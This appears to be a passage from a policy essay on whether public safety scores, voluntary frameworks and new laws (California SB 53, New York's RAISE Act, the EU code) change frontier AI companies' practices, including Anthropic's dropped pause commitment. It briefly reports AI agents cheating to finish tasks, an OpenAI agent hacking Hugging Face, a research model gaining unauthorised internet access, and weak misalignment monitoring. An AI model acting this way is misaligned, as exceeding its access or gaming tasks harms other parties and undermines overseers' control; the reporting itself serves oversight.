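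Several companies show the same split on whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, while Google DeepMind and Meta shared some details through the survey or published related policies. The index gives companies a small reason to publish by rewarding publication, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have said that a grade prompted its policy. The policies are incomplete, and even the best score at or near zero on matters such as how to investigate a complaint.

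The reviewers also thought that companies often contradicted their policies in practice. They judged Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. They cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. A company can copy a policy quickly, but its employees learn whether it is safe to speak up by watching what happens to the first colleague who does.

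Few of the changes that followed public scoring altered a product, and companies publicly credited the scorers with even fewer:

| Change | Company | Kind of change | Link to the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller error gaps | Microsoft and IBM | Product | Both companies referred to the audit |
| Smaller error gap | Megvii | Product | Timing only |
| First model card for a model | AI21 Labs | Disclosure | Published during the scoring |
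| Fuller safety framework | Meta | Disclosure | Timing only, with other likely causes |
| Whistleblowing policy | Anthropic and OpenAI | Disclosure | No known statement |

Disclosure still matters, because outsiders can't criticise tests they have never seen. But a safety document that has become weaker can still earn a good grade for disclosure. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in July 2026, as reviewers praised its detail and its provisions for outside review. In the same edition, they accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as the main news. A company trying to raise its grade could reasonably conclude that adding detail helps more than keeping a difficult promise.

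The practices that would slow a release have hardly changed. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. These trials take time and money, and they compare how well people with access to a model do at a dangerous task with how well people without it do. Almost no company had an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI, which got the most praise for external testing, disclosed that the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. All of these practices would be expensive to change, and after four editions the reviewers still list them as gaps, even at the highest-scoring companies.

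The face-recognition audit got further because it measured the product itself and because fixing the problem helped sales. Gray Swan's test of cheating by AI agents has some of the same advantages. It also measures what products do, and customers dislike agents that cheat to finish a job. If xAI's next models cheat far less often than Grok 4.7 did, and unlisted models do not improve in the same way, that would be the first good evidence since 2018 that a public score had changed how a lagging developer's models behave. Without that comparison, a better result could mean that newer models generally cheat less.

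## Publicity as a signal, and what happens when the leader retreats

Public scoring mostly led AI companies to change their documents, and a company can publish a good document for many reasons. Sceptics call much of this virtue signalling, a display of concern that takes little effort and is meant to impress people. Economists use "signalling" more neutrally, to mean spending money or effort on something visible to show a quality that outsiders cannot observe directly. Their theory helps separate empty displays from informative ones. It also predicts when a careful company will stop setting an example.

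### What a promise can reveal

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree can identify able applicants even if they learned nothing useful while earning it, as long as less able people find it harder to get.

Suppose customers, recruits and regulators can't tell careful AI companies from careless ones. A reputation for care is worth 5 to a company, and publishing a safety policy costs 1. A company that earns the reputation by publishing gains 4 whether or not it is careful, so both kinds publish, and observers can't use the policies to tell them apart. If half the companies are careless, observers might give every publisher half the credit, or 2.5. That still covers the cost, and a company that stopped publishing would look worse than the rest, so they all continue.

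A binding promise can do better. Suppose a company promises to stop training if its safeguards aren't ready. This costs a careful company 3, because its safeguards are nearly ready anyway, and a careless company 8. Only the careful company gains by promising:

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a policy | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Makes a binding promise | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
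| Makes the promise after rivals speed up | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 11 = −6 |

In the bottom row, faster rivals add 3 to each company's cost of pausing. The careful company now loses by keeping its promise, so it withdraws the promise. It cares as much about safety as before, but observers can no longer tell it from a careless company.

Real promises about AI are also weaker signals because the sacrifice comes later, if at all. A student pays for a degree before applying for a job, whereas a developer that promises to pause gives something up only if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. It can benefit from the reputation for years and rewrite the policy before it has to pause. If withdrawing would lose it only 2 in trust, a careless company can make the promise, gain 5 in reputation and come out 3 ahead. The promise is informative only if a company would lose more by breaking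 it than it gained in reputation.

A company's desire for a good reputation is therefore a poor reason to dismiss its safety practice. The careful company in the example profits from its promise, but observers still learn something true from it. The charge of virtue signalling is fair when a careless company could have done the same thing just as easily.

### Policies for show

Sociologists call it "decoupling" when an organisation displays a policy without following it. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them, while their daily work goes on much as before.

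Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for something similar among AI companies in an August 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine others joined later. The study scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

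Companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, so a score of zero doesn't prove a company did nothing. The scores do show that outsiders had little basis for believing the promise about theft, even two years after the first companies made it.

Some inside evidence counts against decoupling at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky joined the company full-time in January 2025 and later led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He says that to make its filters against biological-weapons help work, Anthropic had to build them into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap, deal with complaints about blocked requests, and get other companies that sell access to its models to run them too. Karnofsky believes the filters would be weaker without something very like the policy, because a published goal made busy departments cooperate. He has a stake in the policy, but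 his account of how a document can change daily work is plausible.

The same account is less encouraging about security. Some staff thought Anthropic's standard required it to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it did not cover such employees. Karnofsky considers the stricter version unrealistic in the time available. An outside rater giving credit for the standard could not have known which version the company was following.

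### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready always contained an exception, which the company widened before it dropped the unilateral promise in February 2026. The wording of the first two versions comes from GovAI, and that of the third from Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*:

| Version | When Anthropic might go ahead anyway |
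|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | If a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | If Anthropic no longer believed it had "a significant lead" |

The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model has become a recommendation. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. It will grade its own progress on the roadmap but describes the goals as non-binding.

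Besides its rivals' pace and its ambiguous tests, Anthropic said it made the change because governments had acted slowly and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had described its highest security level, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

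In terms of the example, Anthropic is saying that the cost of keeping the promise rose above 5. That may well be true, but a careless company that had never meant to pause would say the same, so we can't tell from the explanation alone which kind of company Anthropic is.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky defended the change as an improvement, and regretted only that it had taken so long. His most interesting argument was that under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he believed the company hadn't made unreasonable decisions. Such a severe penalty can make a company less honest about its findings, especially when it runs the tests itself.

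Karnofsky also thinks a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The filters were such a target, but protecting models from state hackers within about two years was not achievable unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years. Staff with an impossible target would either gamble on long shots or keep making ordinary improvements and hope the deadline never came.

Pausing alone might also achieve little. Karnofsky expected that in the current political climate a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He has also said that voluntary pauses were never a central aim of these policies, and predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. On that view, the promise that was dropped was one no company would have kept.

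Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were fairly negative at first but became more favourable. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when needed, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, although they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

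### The critics' reply

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but complain that people had relied on it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their arguments. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told one doubter that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger has since replied that he was describing where the lines were, not guaranteeing that they would never move.

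Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputes parts of this but concedes that the company's early statements made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. Thomas calls that poor judgement and accepts a share of the blame.

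If the critics are right, Anthropic gained the reputational benefit of its safety policy in 2023 and withdrew before the policy became most burdensome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, claims that companies reliably abandon expensive safety promises when the time comes to keep them. That is too sweeping as a general rule, since Anthropic did build the filters its policy called for, at a cost it describes as reasonable, but it fits the pause commitment better.

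Karnofsky complained that people treated changes to the policy as dishonourable, but Mowshowitz argues that the prospect of their anger gave the promise its force, which fits the theory closely. Without that prospect, a company would lose nothing by withdrawing. The consequences for Anthropic seem to have been modest. It lost the trust of some specialists, but the Future of Life Institute still ranked it first five months later. A company deciding whether to make a similar promise could reasonably conclude that breaking it would do it little harm.

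Karnofsky's argument about measurement is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. But having an outsider run the tests, or decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, might have relieved the same pressure without removing the pause. Anthropic moved partway towards this with outside reviews of its risk reports, though its policy requires them only in narrow circumstances.

Chris Painter of METR supported the new risk reports but worried that a series of them might describe steadily rising danger without any one report prompting action, whereas crossing a fixed threshold can trigger a response.

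### Weaker texts elsewhere

Anthropic was not the first developer to weaken its text. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found several softer passages:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It "may" show outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may" notify law enforcement |
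| Google DeepMind | It would update its safety arguments after new tests | It "may" update them if monitoring made this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for speeding up AI research gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | The threshold mentions only "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | It named three internal councils that reviewed decisions | It refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

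Neither company explained these changes. The earlier xAI version was a draft, and either company might have strengthened its internal practice while simplifying its public text. Anthropic, by contrast, published long explanations of its retreat, which let outsiders argue with its reasons.

OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 so that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

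The order in which these competitor clauses appeared is consistent with Anthropic's example spreading. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, OpenAI added one in April 2025, and Google DeepMind followed that September. Anthropic credits its safety policy with encouraging rivals to adopt their own, because theirs appeared within months. By the same reasoning, it would deserve some of the blame for its rivals' competitor clauses. But timing is weak evidence in both cases. All three companies faced the same competition, and METR's 2023 guide had suggested that developers leave themselves some flexibility in case incautious rivals raced ahead.

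The retreat from pausing is even harder to trace to one company. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found it at four companies by July 2026, but some of the softening at Google DeepMind and xAI came months before Anthropic dropped its commitment, so Anthropic's announcement can't have caused that part. Researchers at GovAI still worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like the risk reports.

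Competitor clauses can also spread low standards without imitation. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to take 10% more risk than the other currently does. If they take turns using the full allowance, the risk more than doubles after eight moves, although neither company exceeds its rival's risk by more than 10%.

A clause in Anthropic's new policy works in the other direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's protections are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar. If every developer adopted that clause, one company's improvement could lead the others to improve. But the cost condition excludes the expensive measures that companies most need a push to adopt.

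### Costlier examples

A promise that is easy to make is weak evidence of care, so examples where a company's stand hurt it immediately are more telling. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios, the Defense Department cut back its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so the stand seems to have impressed consumers. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, responded differently and within hours had announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use.

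Later that year, both companies slowed some of their own work:

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Paused parts of the development of Astra, an upcoming model | Tests showed major progress in coding and cybersecurity |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Slowed development and began rebuilding its training systems | One of its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July |
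| By late September | Anthropic | Slowed reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards success at tasks | To improve safety after incidents |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed the main training of its next model until January | To improve security and alignment |

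The first two entries come from X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) and the following week's issue. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) describes Anthropic's training slowdown, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the September pause.

The pause on 7 August is the best evidence that a safety framework can affect a decision. OpenAI tested a model, found that it had crossed what X-Risk Daily calls a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and stopped part of the work. Frameworks are meant to produce that sequence, and OpenAI adopted one soon after Anthropic did. If Anthropic's example encouraged OpenAI to write its framework, it may have influenced this decision almost three years later. OpenAI's other two pauses are weaker evidence of its character, because even a careless company might stop after its agent had broken into another company.

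Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's November delay came from a decision to require better security and alignment (making a model reliably follow its developers' intentions) before training the next generation. No incident preceded the delay. The company postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was also good publicity, and Lotz (2026) put it in the headline, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

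The six-week delay probably postponed dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median postponement of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. One reason may be that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, so it could start training later with better methods. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing on the group's behalf, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

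If the low estimate is right, the delay is also a weaker signal of care, because Anthropic lost less progress than six weeks suggests and a less careful company might do the same for the publicity. But postponing a product can cost a company revenue even when research continues, so two to three days probably understates the sacrifice. The delay is better evidence of care than a policy document, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much better.

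Rivals have had little time to respond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, noted two days later that OpenAI also wanted to pace development, but OpenAI had begun slowing down in August, so it was hardly following Anthropic's November example. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear not to have matched the delay by early December. If companies do copy it, the leading two seem more likely to match each other's delays than to persuade the weakest to join.

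Amodei's theory may also make it harder for Anthropic to keep a safeguard that slows it down. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company because it has more influence over the others, but he admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that accepts this has two reasons to abandon such a safeguard, since keeping it would mean losing both business and the influence that was supposed to make its example worth following. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic would make that decision itself.

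### Is the exemplar good enough to copy?

Even an exemplar that keeps its standard may have set it too low. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

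A competitor that copied those safeguards would therefore not necessarily have equally low risk. Any developer whose models had similar limits would share some of the protection, even without copying the safeguards. As models improve, that protection will fade, and the safeguards will matter much more.

The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company that relied on the published account would think too favourably of the practices it was copying.

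The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say its feedback did not change their conclusions. The review was not what a company would get by simply paying for flattery.

In May, METR had also concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. After getting much more access, METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for automated research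 and for new biological and chemical weapons, so other companies are copying a standard that changed again within six months.

Some evidence will never reach imitators. METR's separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. This was a sensible precaution, since the same details could help a careless company build more powerful models, but it means competitors can read METR's conclusions and can't check much of the reasoning.

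Anthropic's candour about its mistakes may be more useful to copy than its safeguards. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several mistakes from the August report, including a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour and unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources. Other developers can check their own systems for the same errors.

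Inviting a critic is also fairly easy to copy. Any developer could write down why it believes its models are safe, show outsiders a fuller version and let them publish their disagreements. But a developer that lags on safety would probably fare worse in such a review than Anthropic did, which gives it a good reason not to volunteer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a company can be the best available and still be inadequate. If competitors take Anthropic's practice as the standard, they may stop at a level that METR already considers too low.

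## From voluntary example to legal minimum

Laws can bind developers that ignore praise, bad grades and their rivals' example. If lawmakers make the best companies' practice a legal requirement, the weakest companies have to adopt it too. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, counted this among the frameworks' main purposes from the beginning.

### Karnofsky's argument and the objection to it

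Karnofsky argues that a government can much more easily require something companies already do than something nobody has tried. In his experience, officials care a great deal about whether a safeguard is feasible without slowing the industry down, and several developers' use of a safeguard eases that concern. In 2023 he thought that if politicians became keen to reduce AI risk, they would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum and add stricter rules, and that if they did not, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

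He once hoped that laws might follow if companies merely agreed that an ambitious safety regime was desirable. He now puts more weight on companies adopting safeguards that don't slow them down, so that governments can require more of those safeguards over time. By February 2026 he thought that much of the most promising legislation amounted to requiring a policy like Anthropic's, and that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses.

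The same reasoning implies that laws will be weak. If lawmakers require only what companies do willingly, they will leave out whatever companies find too expensive. Companies can also cite their own policies as a reason to wait, which is part of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint about Anthropic. And when a leader drops a promise, officials may decide that it was never realistic. Karnofsky partly agrees. He thought Anthropic's retreat from pausing might persuade regulators that the companies' recommendations were cheap talk, or that they could not leave safety to companies, and he considered both conclusions mostly true.

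### California's two attempts

California's legislature has tried twice to regulate frontier AI, first with a bill that went well beyond company practice and then with one that stayed close to it. The first, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, install a way to shut models down and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he wanted rules that were based on evidence and could adapt to the technology.

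Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The full duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of computing power, and that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must:

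- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, including how far it involved outside evaluators
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
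- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation.

These thresholds leave out smaller developers. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or companies behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definitions.

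### What legislators took from companies

In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators wrote that major developers had already established safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. This closely resembles Karnofsky's argument. The findings name no company, however, so they only indirectly support Anthropic's claim that it helped inform the law.

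The bill's supporters also relied on existing practice. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, wrote in a letter reprinted by the California Senate Rules Committee that the duties were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that the bill required an impractical amount of planning and documentation. Twelve companies have already published such plans, which weakens that objection.

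The twelve frameworks that METR and SaferAI examined show which parts of company practice became law:

| Practice | Among the twelve companies | In SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Nine had them | Companies must describe theirs |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Eleven promised it | Companies must describe how |
| Updating the framework | All twelve explained how | At least a yearly review |
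| Encouraging staff to speak up | Eight scored 10% or less | Anonymous reporting channel and a ban on retaliation |
| Conditions for stopping development | Eight had them | No such duty |

The law turned an uncommon whistleblowing practice into a duty, which is what supporters of publicity hope for. It did not require companies to set conditions for stopping development, although two-thirds of the companies had already written such conditions down. These written conditions are not yet a practice, because a company may never have to act on them.

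The law had models besides Anthropic and its rivals. According to the Secure AI Project, some of the contents the law requires mirror parts of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the governor's experts cited prominently. Companies' scores on that index fell back in 2025, but it may have had a more lasting effect through legislation.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that voluntary policies weakened the law. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, but *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, and Newsom had already vetoed the tougher approach. The lobbying and the veto might have produced a weak law even if no company had written a voluntary policy.

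### New York's bill moves towards California's

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Alex Bores, a sponsor, defended the bill by saying that it only "put those commitments into law", as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports. He had a point, since companies had promised at Seoul not to deploy models in extreme cases.

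New York later dropped the ban. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original article and substituted a text close to California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's finding about "industry best practice" almost word for word and lists the same ten topics for a framework in the same order. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

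New York kept some stricter terms. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. They must also help fund a new office that can write further rules, and file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's law had itself become an example, and it pulled a more ambitious bill down towards its own level. But it has raised standards in states that might otherwise have had none. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

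The federal government may still interfere with state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge those that hindered a light-touch national standard, though *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act has strict duties for general-purpose AI, and the strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it covers smaller models. Developers can show that they comply by voluntarily following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set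 criteria.

Much of the code resembles Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, including the tiers of dangerous capability and the security measures against theft. It also contains something close to a pause commitment. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria set out in its own framework, so each company still decides what counts as acceptable. It must also normally bring in independent evaluators.

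Anthropic lists the code among the rules that its policy's principles helped inform. The code's resemblance to the policy is consistent with that claim, but the experts began drafting after the Seoul summit, by which time sixteen companies had promised similar documents, so Anthropic's contribution is hard to isolate.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
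| Where the framework goes | Company's website | Company's website | AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |

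### What the laggards did

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the code in 2025. The companies with the lowest safety grades responded in very different ways:

| Company | European code | Safety framework | AI Safety Index score, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Refused to sign | Published February 2025, then revised | 1.10 to 1.32 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Final version August 2025 | 1.17 to 0.65 |
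| Mistral | Signed in full | None published | Not rated, then 0.33 |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Did not sign | None published | All three fell |

Whether a company signed the code was a poor predictor of what it did next. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, yet it was the only company in the table whose score rose. Meta was still subject to the Act and to SB 53, so it had legal reasons to improve its documents.

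xAI published its final framework in the same month that the European duties began, which is reasonable evidence that the law prompted the document. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that nothing in xAI's procedures connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which made the thresholds effectively non-binding. They gave the framework a D, and the company's overall score fell by more than 40% during the first months of SB 53. Some of that drop may reflect xAI's failure to answer the institute's latest survey.

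Mistral's result is the hardest to explain for anyone who expects law to improve the weakest developers' safety practices. Mistral is based in France, under the most demanding of the three sets of rules, and signed the whole code, but it ranked last of the nine companies in the summer of 2026, with an F for its safety framework.

Part of the explanation may be that, under the code, companies send their frameworks to the AI Office and must publish a summary only where that helps to manage the risk. Mistral could have filed a good framework that the reviewers never saw. The reviewers also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could start imposing fines. But filing privately doesn't fulfil Mistral's promise at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. A good unpublished framework also wouldn't explain Mistral's weak results on safety benchmarks, which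 the reviewers criticised too. If Mistral's models and documents have not improved by mid-2027, after a year in which the Commission could fine it, delay will no longer be a good explanation.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require a company to write a policy, publish it and follow it. Suppose two developers each train a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. One has promised not to release such a model without tested filters, and the other has promised to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both release without filters. The first has broken its policy and could face a fine, while the second may have complied. The more careful promise therefore carries the greater legal risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend vague ones.

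Existing frameworks could all satisfy a duty to have one, despite their loose wording and their differences. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and they describe what would count as a violation under SB 53 as legally unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that frameworks differ in their thresholds, in how often companies test, and in whether the planned response includes deleting a dangerous model or only pausing work on it.

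The laws would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment either. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That would make it harder to soften a policy without explanation, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025, but a company can still weaken its policy if it gives a reason. Anthropic also meets its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can keep its more ambitious goals in a different document from the one the law enforces.

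The fines are small, too. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the minimum at which the full duties apply. The publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general would probably hurt more than the fine, though a company could be fined for several violations at once. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may deter some companies from describing safeguards they don't have.

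Another gap became apparent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires a report only after death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, unless a model deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Wiener called the choice of the narrower law a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it. OpenAI's own embarrassing failure apparently changed its position more than any rival's good example had.

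Regulators could make the existing duties more demanding without new legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the level of detail required in a framework as one of the main choices California still has to make. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, co-led the governor's expert group and now works at Anthropic. SB 53 also requires companies to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so if most leading developers adopted a practice, the others could have to address it in writing. New York's new office can go further by making its own rules.

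A regulator can't tell from any of this whether a company's safeguards work, which is what inspectors check at nuclear plants. California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits of AI developers, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 already included audits.
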